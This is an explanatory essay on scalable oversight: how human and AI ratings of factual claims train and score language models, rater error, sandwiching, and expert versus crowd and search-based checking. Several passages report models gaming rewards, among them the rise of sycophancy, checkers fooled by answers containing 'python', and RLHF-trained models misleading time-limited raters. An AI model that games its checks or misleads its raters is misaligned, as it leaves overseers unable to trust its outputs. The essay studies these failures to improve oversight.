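# Who should rate factual claims when raters know less than the model

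## Why is it hard to rate a factual answer when the model knows more than the rater?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to answer questions partly from ratings. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Developers use these ratings to train models and to measure how good they are. This works as long as the rater can tell a true answer from a false one. But a rater without medical training who reads two confident paragraphs about a drug interaction may be unable to tell which is wrong, and the model may well know more pharmacology than they do. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback when the people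 judging it have limited skill and time.

Factual claims are a relatively clear-cut case, because a right answer exists even if the rater cannot identify it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the same assumption and addresses how to train a model well when its raters know less than it does and make systematic errors.

### How ratings become training signals and test scores

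The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer $y$ to another answer $y'$ is

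$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

An answer that raters prefer to its rival three times out of four therefore scores about 1.1 points higher. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores. The 1.1-point lead triples the odds of the preferred answer against its rival when $\beta=1$ and multiplies them by nine when $\beta=2$.

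This procedure scores an answer by predicting whether raters would have approved it. Their approval is only a guess at whether the answer is correct, and the procedure includes no other check of whether it is true.

Some training replaces human comparisons with an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In testing, the model answers a set of questions, and its score is the share of answers that the raters or the checker accept.

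Long answers need to be split up before they are rated, because one verdict on a whole page does not show which part is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people rate single sentences from a model's answers, partly because good reference labels (the verdicts researchers treat as correct when they score the raters) were easier to collect at that level. The study's AI checker splits each sentence further into separate claims. For each claim, it searches the web for evidence, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a rating. It then rates the whole sentence.

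The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912" contains three claims. Two are true, but she won the second prize in 1911, so the sentence is inaccurate. A rater who checks each claim separately will probably catch the error, while one who reads for general plausibility probably won't. Splitting an answer into claims makes each judgement smaller, but it doesn't give the rater missing knowledge, and it can miss an answer that misleads by omission. The label scheme also matters. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong rating.

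### A rater who is right 75% of the time

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 90% of them are true. A rater checks them all and is right 75% of the time, on true and false answers alike. (The figure is realistic: individual crowd raters, paid non-experts recruited online, scored 75.1% on the task that Jain and colleagues set.)

| | 900 true answers | 100 false answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater accepts | 675 | 25 |
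| Rater rejects | 225 | 75 |

The rater rejects 300 of the 1,000 answers, but only 75 of those are false, so three in four rejections are mistakes. Overall, the rater judges 750 answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would judge 900 correctly.

As models improve, it also becomes harder for a rater to do better than accepting every answer. If 99% of the answers were true, the same rater would reject about 255 of them, of which fewer than eight would be false. So it isn't enough to show that a rating method beats chance or unaided raters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also test whether a method outperforms "simple deference to the model". Many methods that look helpful struggle to do so.

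Accuracy is not the whole story, though. The rater who accepts everything is useless for training, because every answer earns the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The 75% rater does separate good from bad to some extent: of the 700 accepted answers, 96% are true. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for one common training algorithm the quantity that decides the direction of learning is

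$$J = \text{(share of true answers accepted)} - \text{(share of false answers accepted)}$$

$J$ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the 75% rater and 1 − 1 = 0 for the rater who accepts everything. In their analysis, a model improves when $J$ is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below zero. A smaller positive $J$ slows learning but does not change where the model ends up.

Rater errors also distort test scores. The rater who is right 75% of the time would report that the model gets 70% of its answers right, not 90%, and would see a gap of only 5 points, not 10, between this model and one that is right 80% of the time. Anyone who knew the rater's error rates could recover the true score by calculating (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.90. So a mediocre rater can still be useful if the mistakes are random.

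### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Rating mistakes are random if their rate depends only on whether the answer is true or false, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) uses this distinction for automatic checkers, and it also applies to people. A majority vote can correct random mistakes. If seven raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 93% of the time. But if all seven believe the same myth, they will all accept an answer that repeats it, and the vote won't correct the mistake.

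Training makes the difference larger, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic mistake. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, and introduced controlled errors into the program's grading. Moderate random error slowed learning but left final performance much the same. A rule that wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

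The harm to training came from wrong answers that the checker accepted. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with arbitrary numbers, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. The checker's initial average error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A rater who knows a subject only roughly is probably most like the checker that accepted near misses.

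It is less clear how far to trust this outside arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found broadly the same pattern, but with exceptions in both directions. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and some leaky checkers do little harm because the model never finds the leak. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and almost all the training studies used Qwen models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that noise in practice is often systematic and ambiguous, so real labelling errors may be worse than artificial ones.

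The most fully worked-out example for human ratings is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer on average, measured in log-odds, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it.

To measure how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction, researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the top-scoring one made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest.

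Raters may lean towards a falsehood because they prefer a supportive tone. Shapira and colleagues also point to raters who share the user's misconception. A better-informed rater would fix this second problem.

### An experiment with human raters, and what later work found

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on people. The team trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose between two answers while able to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). For the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science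 students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Raters earned more money for correct ratings. The reference labels came from readers without a time limit and from full sets of software tests.

| Task | Rater error, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
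| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance. The models had become more convincing, and the raters were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

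Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the widely cited reading of this result as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passages at all. In those cases, neither model could tell right answers from wrong ones, so there was little to learn except how to be persuasive.

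They repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model, by restoring the full text, switching to a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

The original team defended the design in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique. They wrote that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes either, and that many companies' training software truncates text. This fairly describes some rating work, but the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages.

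Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The study's measurements of people therefore still show that raters got worse when they judged those outputs under those time limits. We can't tell from the experiment how often a well-built training run would produce such outputs.

### What the rater lacks, and four ways to supply it

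The people in the reading task could understand the passages but had no time to search them. They lacked verification access, meaning the sources, tools and time that a rater has for checking a claim. A rater may instead lack subject knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowd rating works for simple image labels but fails on questions such as whether health advice is clinically appropriate. It also argues that using AI judges does not solve the problem, since two models can agree with each other and both disagree with an expert. A rater with good sources and some background may still be unable to follow the argument, because it has too many steps or because the work is hard to read, as with some of the programs in the 2024 study.

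Developers have four main arrangements to choose from:

- Expert raters, who have training in the subject of the claim, bring the knowledge with them, at a high price and in short supply.
- Non-expert raters with search tools get verification access and have to make up for missing knowledge by looking things up.
- Raters with AI help see either a critique, which is an AI-written statement of what is wrong with an answer, or evidence that an AI has gathered.
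- In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing verdicts and a judge, the rater who reads the exchange, decides between them.

The last two use AI systems to help check AI systems, which again raises the question of how much raters should defer to AI, since a rater who follows its help blindly adds nothing to it.

### Sandwiching: scoring non-experts against experts

To compare these arrangements, researchers need questions that they can answer but the raters can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get them in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which Recchia and colleagues credit as the source of the idea, with a forerunner in 2019 work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. The method is called sandwiching because the model sits between two groups: non-experts, who know less about the subject than it does, and experts, who know more or can at least settle the answer. The non-experts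 supervise the model using the help being tested, and the experts take no part until the end, when their verdicts serve as the reference labels. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap that remains between the results under non-expert and expert supervision.

A sandwiching experiment needs to report the model's own accuracy alongside that of non-experts, experts, and non-experts with the model's help. Suppose non-experts alone are right 60% of the time, experts 90%, and non-experts with the model's help 75%. The help has closed half the gap between non-experts and experts. But if the model alone is right 85% of the time, a non-expert who copied its answers would have closed five sixths of the gap. Bowman and colleagues reported the model's own score in an early test in 2022.

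The design also depends on the experts in its top layer. If their labels are wrong, a rater who is right loses marks. For some questions, there may be no suitable expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so no single person may be able to fully answer a problem that crosses fields. It proposes asking each specialist for less than a full answer. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease with confidence without knowing what the patient has.

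## How much better are experts at judging factual answers?

Sandwiching treats experts' verdicts as correct, so it matters how good those verdicts are. That depends on what "expert" means. It can mean someone with subject knowledge, such as a pharmacologist rating an answer about drugs; someone skilled at rating, who can apply a labelling guide and notice when a source doesn't quite support a claim; or just someone careful, who reads the whole answer and checks instead of guessing. These qualities don't always go together. Professional fact-checkers, for instance, have outdone historians at judging unfamiliar websites.

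Most comparisons of experts with crowd raters change subject knowledge, care, screening and pay all at once. This makes it hard to decide whom to hire, because a screening test and a decent hourly rate can get careful work from raters, while subject knowledge takes years of training. Much of the measured gap seems to come from care and screening, and the separate effect of subject knowledge is harder to find in the data.

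### Careful raters without special knowledge

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4, then a leading model, write twelve answers to each of 40 everyday questions. Some answers were correct, and others contained deliberate factual or language mistakes. Half were about 50 words long, and the rest were about 100. Raters saw two answers to the same question side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie.

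The crowd raters were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and all had long records of accepted work. The "experts" were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries. They were not specialists, and the questions didn't require specialist knowledge. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, as well as "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

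Wu and Aji scored the versions with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A version rated $d$ points above another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Their ratings convert as follows:

| Comparison | Share won by the correct answer: crowd raters | Share won by the correct answer: graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct vs one minor error | 52% | 54% |
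| Correct vs about three minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Correct vs about three major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short and correct vs long with major errors | 42% | 69% |

The crowd raters hardly distinguished correct answers from badly wrong ones, and they preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. The graduates caught most of the major errors, but a single minor error, typically an invented name or a wrong number, barely affected their judgments either. Raters of factual claims most need to catch this kind of error.

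A preference for style over accuracy can't fully explain the crowd's results. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd still rated short answers with major errors about the same as short correct ones (955 and 963).

The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 per version, so their figures are rough. They spent about two minutes on each. Even in 2023, the AI raters were better at choosing the correct answer over the one with major errors. By the same conversion, GPT-4 did so 97% of the time, though it had written both answers. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model that had written neither, did so 88% of the time.

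*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper contrast in a hiring test run before a study of long summaries. Raters saw a clause from the summary of a science fiction story and decided whether the story supported it. The researchers had falsified half the clauses by negating them or swapping a name. The stories ran to about 5,000 words and contained everything the rater needed, so subject knowledge didn't help.

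Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's quality badge were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time. On a test that is half true and half false, the training signal $J$ from the previous section equals twice the accuracy minus one. So $J$ is 0.24 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.80 for the freelancers, more than three times as much.

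The freelancers were not expensive. Krishna and colleagues interviewed nine, kept the six who scored at least 85% on the screening test, and paid them $15 to $16.50 an hour. In a related test, freelancers took a median of 41 seconds per clause, so a typical clause cost under 20 cents. The comparison can't separate the effects of writing experience, hourly pay and willingness to read a whole story. But a developer who needs people to check claims against a given source can probably get most of the benefit by screening raters, without looking for specialists.

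### What kappa measures

Krishna and colleagues also measured how much the raters agreed with one another. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. Two raters who agree on 80% of items when they would agree on 50% by chance have a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

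The Mechanical Turk workers had a kappa of 0.15 and the freelancers 0.71. Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so raters who share a misconception can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If raters with accuracy $a$ judge a test that is half true and half false, and make independent mistakes equally often on true and false items, their expected kappa is $(2a-1)^2$. That gives 0.06 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.64 for the freelancers. Both groups agreed more than this, which suggests that some of their mistakes fell on the same clauses. A majority vote removes fewer of these shared mistakes than it would independent ones.

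Agreement was also lower on technical material. In the main study, the freelancers' kappa was 0.74 on the stories but 0.53 on summaries of biomedical articles, even though Krishna and colleagues gave the biomedical work only to freelancers experienced in reading such articles.

### What subject knowledge adds

GPQA ("Graduate-level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of science questions designed to isolate subject knowledge. Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, had specialists and skilled non-experts with web access answer the same questions. This made it well suited to sandwiching, as long as models performed at a level between the two groups.

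As of September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which covers a subset of the GPQA questions, was 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* also calls GPQA "clearly saturated". A specialist checking the top model's answers would now have to be right on more than 95% of the questions to do better than simply accepting them all.

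A small experiment found little sign that subject knowledge matters in judging medical claims, where one would most expect it to. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) gave ten medical claims from Twitter to nine master's students in computational linguistics, who volunteered on site, and to ten people with a background in medicine or biomedicine, whom they recruited online at £9 an hour. Everyone searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, with partial grades in between.

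Individuals agreed poorly within both groups. Average kappa between pairs was 0.24 among the students and 0.22 among the people with medical backgrounds. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed much better, matching on eight of the ten claims (kappa 0.65). On the other two, the medical group found support and the students found no usable evidence.

Wührl and colleagues conclude that subject expertise made no substantial difference to reliability. But reliability here means only agreement between raters, and the experiment had no independent reference labels to check who was right. Neither group's majority refuted any claim, so the experiment couldn't test whether people with medical training are better at catching false ones. The medical group also worked anonymously online, which may have made them less careful. Students more often drew opposite verdicts from the same article, a hint that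 knowledge helped with reading the evidence.

Practice at rating may have mattered more than expertise. Two in-house raters, who had no medical training but plenty of experience labelling medical posts, agreed on every verdict in a trial batch of ten claims. They worked under different conditions from either crowd, so the comparison isn't clean.

### Near-experts and deep experts

A better way to isolate subject knowledge is to have the same people judge questions they know more and less well. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They hired five people, four with doctorates, to judge long reports that AI research tools had written on computer science questions. In the near-expert condition, four of the five picked existing questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew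 intimately, ideally from their own research.

An AI rater judged the same reports. Hwang and colleagues then selected the ten questions in each condition where people and the AI disagreed most. They asked the experts to reconsider 151 disagreements about whether a passage was relevant to the question, and showed them the AI's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective.

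Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only about 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the AI's answer significantly more often than deep experts did (p = 0.004), while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

Since nearly the same people were in both conditions, differences in general care or rating skill can't easily explain this. But someone who wrote the question might also be more attached to their first answer. We also can't tell whether switching was a mistake, since the near-experts may have corrected their own error or followed the AI into one, which is called over-reliance. Relevance depends more on judgement than factual truth does, so the effect could be smaller for claims that a source can settle.

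The result suggests that a doctorate in the right field doesn't reliably make a rater's judgment independent of the model. The AI rater's overall verdicts matched those of near-experts 67% of the time and those of deep experts 59% of the time. The two groups' questions differed and the samples were small (60 and 75 comparisons), but a developer who checks an AI rater only against near-experts may overestimate the rater's reliability.

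A follow-up study tested a task closer to factual rating. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing checked whether cited sources fully supported 80 claims from the reports. They agreed with the AI rater 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the researchers judged the support incomplete and the AI judged it complete. Again, no third party judged who was right, but the researchers clearly applied a stricter standard.

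Rating at this depth costs far more than checking a clause against a story. The five experts earned about $31 an hour on average and took about 90 minutes to compare three reports in detail, so each comparison cost roughly $46.

### How often specialists agree that something is wrong

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of specialists, in which 45 scientists assessed peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and AI systems wrote the rest. The scientists chose papers they felt qualified to assess. They spent 469 hours on 2,960 individual criticisms, first deciding whether the main point of each was correct and clearly stated.

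Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, which sounds good, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. The reason is that they accepted most criticisms. The published figures imply the following counts:

| Verdicts of the two scientists | Criticisms |
| --- | --- |
| Both accepted | 743 |
| One accepted, one rejected | about 129 |
| Both rejected | about 36 |

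On average, a scientist accepted 89% of the criticisms. Two people who each accepted 89% at random would agree about 80% of the time. The scientists agreed more often than that, but only by a little over a quarter of the difference between chance and perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a known distortion that arises when one label dominates. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in such cases and comes out at 0.82. That figure fairly describes agreement across all the criticisms, but the rejected ones matter more to someone who wants to find false claims. Of the roughly 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 36, or 22%. The scientists did better on AI-written criticisms, where kappa was 0.47 and both rejected about 37% of those that either rejected.

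This will become more of a problem as models improve. When most of what a model writes is true, two specialists can agree about almost every claim and still flag mostly different errors. Part of the disagreement here may come from the instructions, which told scientists to reject a criticism if they had even a slight doubt.

Skewed labels also make it hard to compare AI raters with people. Kim and colleagues had three models judge the same 908 criticisms, and all three agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with them on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But a rater who called every criticism correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time, so these rates don't show whether an AI can replace a specialist at spotting errors.

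The scientists' comments show more clearly what specialists contribute. Their most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know the norms of the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that the authors hadn't published enough detail in a particle physics paper for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that this was true but irrelevant, because the researchers keep such material within CERN, the European physics laboratory, and nobody expects them to release it.

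Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers claiming something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, and the scientist pointed to the lines that described the correction. A patient non-expert with the manuscript could have caught that mistake, but would have been much less likely to know about the custom at CERN.

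Specialists also vary in quality. The scientists judged 92.3% of criticisms from each paper's best-rated human reviewer to be correct, compared with 79.1% from the worst-rated. The AI reviewers fell in between, at 82–86%. The same scientists rated the reviewers and judged the criticisms, so one judgment may have influenced the other. Even so, a gap of 13 points among reviewers for leading journals is a reason to weight an expert's vote by track record and not by credentials alone.

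### Errors in the experts' own answer keys

If individual experts make mistakes, the answer keys they write will contain mistakes too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of the same name, made up of very difficult academic questions from a large group of outside contributors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised the benchmark.

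In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Some of the published papers could themselves be wrong, so 29% may be too high an estimate of plain mistakes.

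*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later examined 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. The questions were chosen for a different purpose, so the 16% error rate may not hold for the whole benchmark.

A lack of subject knowledge is probably not the main cause. The Decoder reports that the benchmark's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. These experts were short of time, much like the raters in the 2024 reading experiment who had three minutes to search a long passage.

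Building a test from questions that models fail can increase the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models give the official answer to 80% of the others. If the organisers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Similarly, expert errors will be much more common among the cases where a strong model disagrees with an expert than in the expert's work as a whole.

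If 16% of the reference labels in an experiment are wrong, a rater who is always right will score 84%, and one who shares the experts' mistakes can score higher.

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the benchmark, shows how specialised the errors can be. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations. In theory the rate is exactly 1, since the acceptance rule compares two identical probabilities. In a chemistry question, wrong molecular masses had left the problem with no consistent solution. A reader could find either mistake by working through the problem,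 but probably not in a few minutes.

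## What can non-experts do with search tools and time?

A non-expert with a search engine and enough time might catch some of the errors that hurried specialists let into Humanity's Last Exam, and might do better still on the simpler claims that make up most chatbot answers. Search can't replace expertise everywhere, since GPQA includes questions that stump skilled non-experts with full web access, but most claims are easier than those questions.

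A rater who checks a claim by searching has to choose a query, pick a page from the results, judge whether the page is reliable, and decide whether it settles the claim. Mistakes in the first two steps are especially hard to notice, because the rater never sees the pages that a better query would have found.

### Choosing a query and a page

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to check popular recent news articles online, some of them false, while a browser add-on logged their queries and Google's top ten results. About 9% of the queries were the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these pasted queries returned at least one site with a poor score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, compared with 21% of other queries. Part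 of the gap arose because the false article appeared in its own search results, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when it was excluded.

One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the full phrase, so searching for it led people to sites that repeated the story. A rater who pastes a sentence from an AI's answer into a search box runs a similar risk, because the closest match to a false sentence may be a page with the same mistake.

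A search can also return results from the very source being checked. In *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students assessed live websites while thinking aloud. One historian wanted to know who was behind the site minimumwage.com. She searched for *minimum wage.com*, without quotation marks or other keywords, and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. Adding *conservative?* didn't help, so she went back to reading the site.

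In another task, people had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure. One fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the search results before she clicked. She skipped the first three, which all came from the group behind the lawsuit, and opened news reports and Wikipedia. A historian went to the primary source, the original court filing, which is good practice in an archive. But the filing never named the funder, and he spent nearly three of his five minutes on it.

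### Judging whether a source is reliable

None of the tasks required specialist knowledge of the topic, so the three groups' results are a fairly clean measure of skill at checking sources. The historians might have expected to do well, since they evaluate documents for a living.

| Task | Best possible score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess a small, ideological group of paediatricians | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
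| Find out who runs minimumwage.com, without prompting | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Find and confirm who funded the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

In the first task, people compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians split from it over adoption by same-sex couples and has a few hundred members. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

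The fact-checkers did well mostly by leaving the page. On average, they spent 32 seconds on the College's site before looking elsewhere for information about the organisation, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the historians stayed and judged the site by its contents. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, which included respected journals, and several took them as a reason to trust it. The students often judged the site by its logo, layout or lack of advertisements.

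These scores measure how well people judged a source, which isn't quite the same as judging a claim, because an unreliable organisation can publish true claims. In the lawsuit task, one student found the correct funder in 34 seconds on a campaign site run by a teachers' union. He would have scored badly because the rubric gave more credit for better sources and a second confirmation. The samples were also small, and two of the ten historians searched much like the fact-checkers. Still, the gaps in the first two tasks are large, and the fact-checkers' methods look teachable. A developer who wants people to check claims on the open web should probably hire or train for this skill before looking for people with doctorates.

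### When searching makes false stories more believable

Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021 to test whether searching helps ordinary people recognise false news. Participants rated popular articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine, with or without an instruction to search online first. The reference label for each article was the most common verdict among a panel of professional fact-checkers, usually five.

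Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment, and it also tended to raise belief in true ones. The last column below shows the effect on true articles minus the effect on false ones, which is the change in the training signal $J$.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in $J$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 | +1.5 |
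| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, recorded searches | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The changes in $J$ are small, go in both directions, and could be mostly noise, so searching didn't clearly make people better or worse at telling true from false. It did make them more willing to believe whatever they were checking. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true switched to "false".

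The quality of search results seems to matter. In the fifth experiment, people whose results included a fair share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. People who saw only highly reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it. Result quality wasn't randomly assigned, because people's own queries determined what they saw. But the comparison gives little sign that good results helped people reject a false story.

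The labels are also uncertain, because agreement among the professionals was modest (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42). When the analysis kept only false articles that would still be labelled false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) reported a contrary result. After 104 people watched misleading videos and searched for information about them, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already sceptical before they searched, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject the videos.

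Viral news is unusually hard to check by searching, because other low-quality sites copy the story and fact-checks arrive late or never. An AI's mistake about a protein or a treaty probably has fewer websites promoting it. Search engines have also changed since 2021. But people checking an AI's claims probably still tend to treat a few matching pages as confirmation.

### Asking the model instead of the web

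*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study, suggested that non-experts could do well without outside sources. Participants questioned an unreliable Anthropic assistant in a chat window. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high school to professional level. The other used questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story.

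People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. Participants thought cross-examining the model had helped. The results come from only four people per task, each answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because that person scored higher alone than the model did, which didn't fit the sandwiching design.

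Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit well with the cross-examination explanation. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

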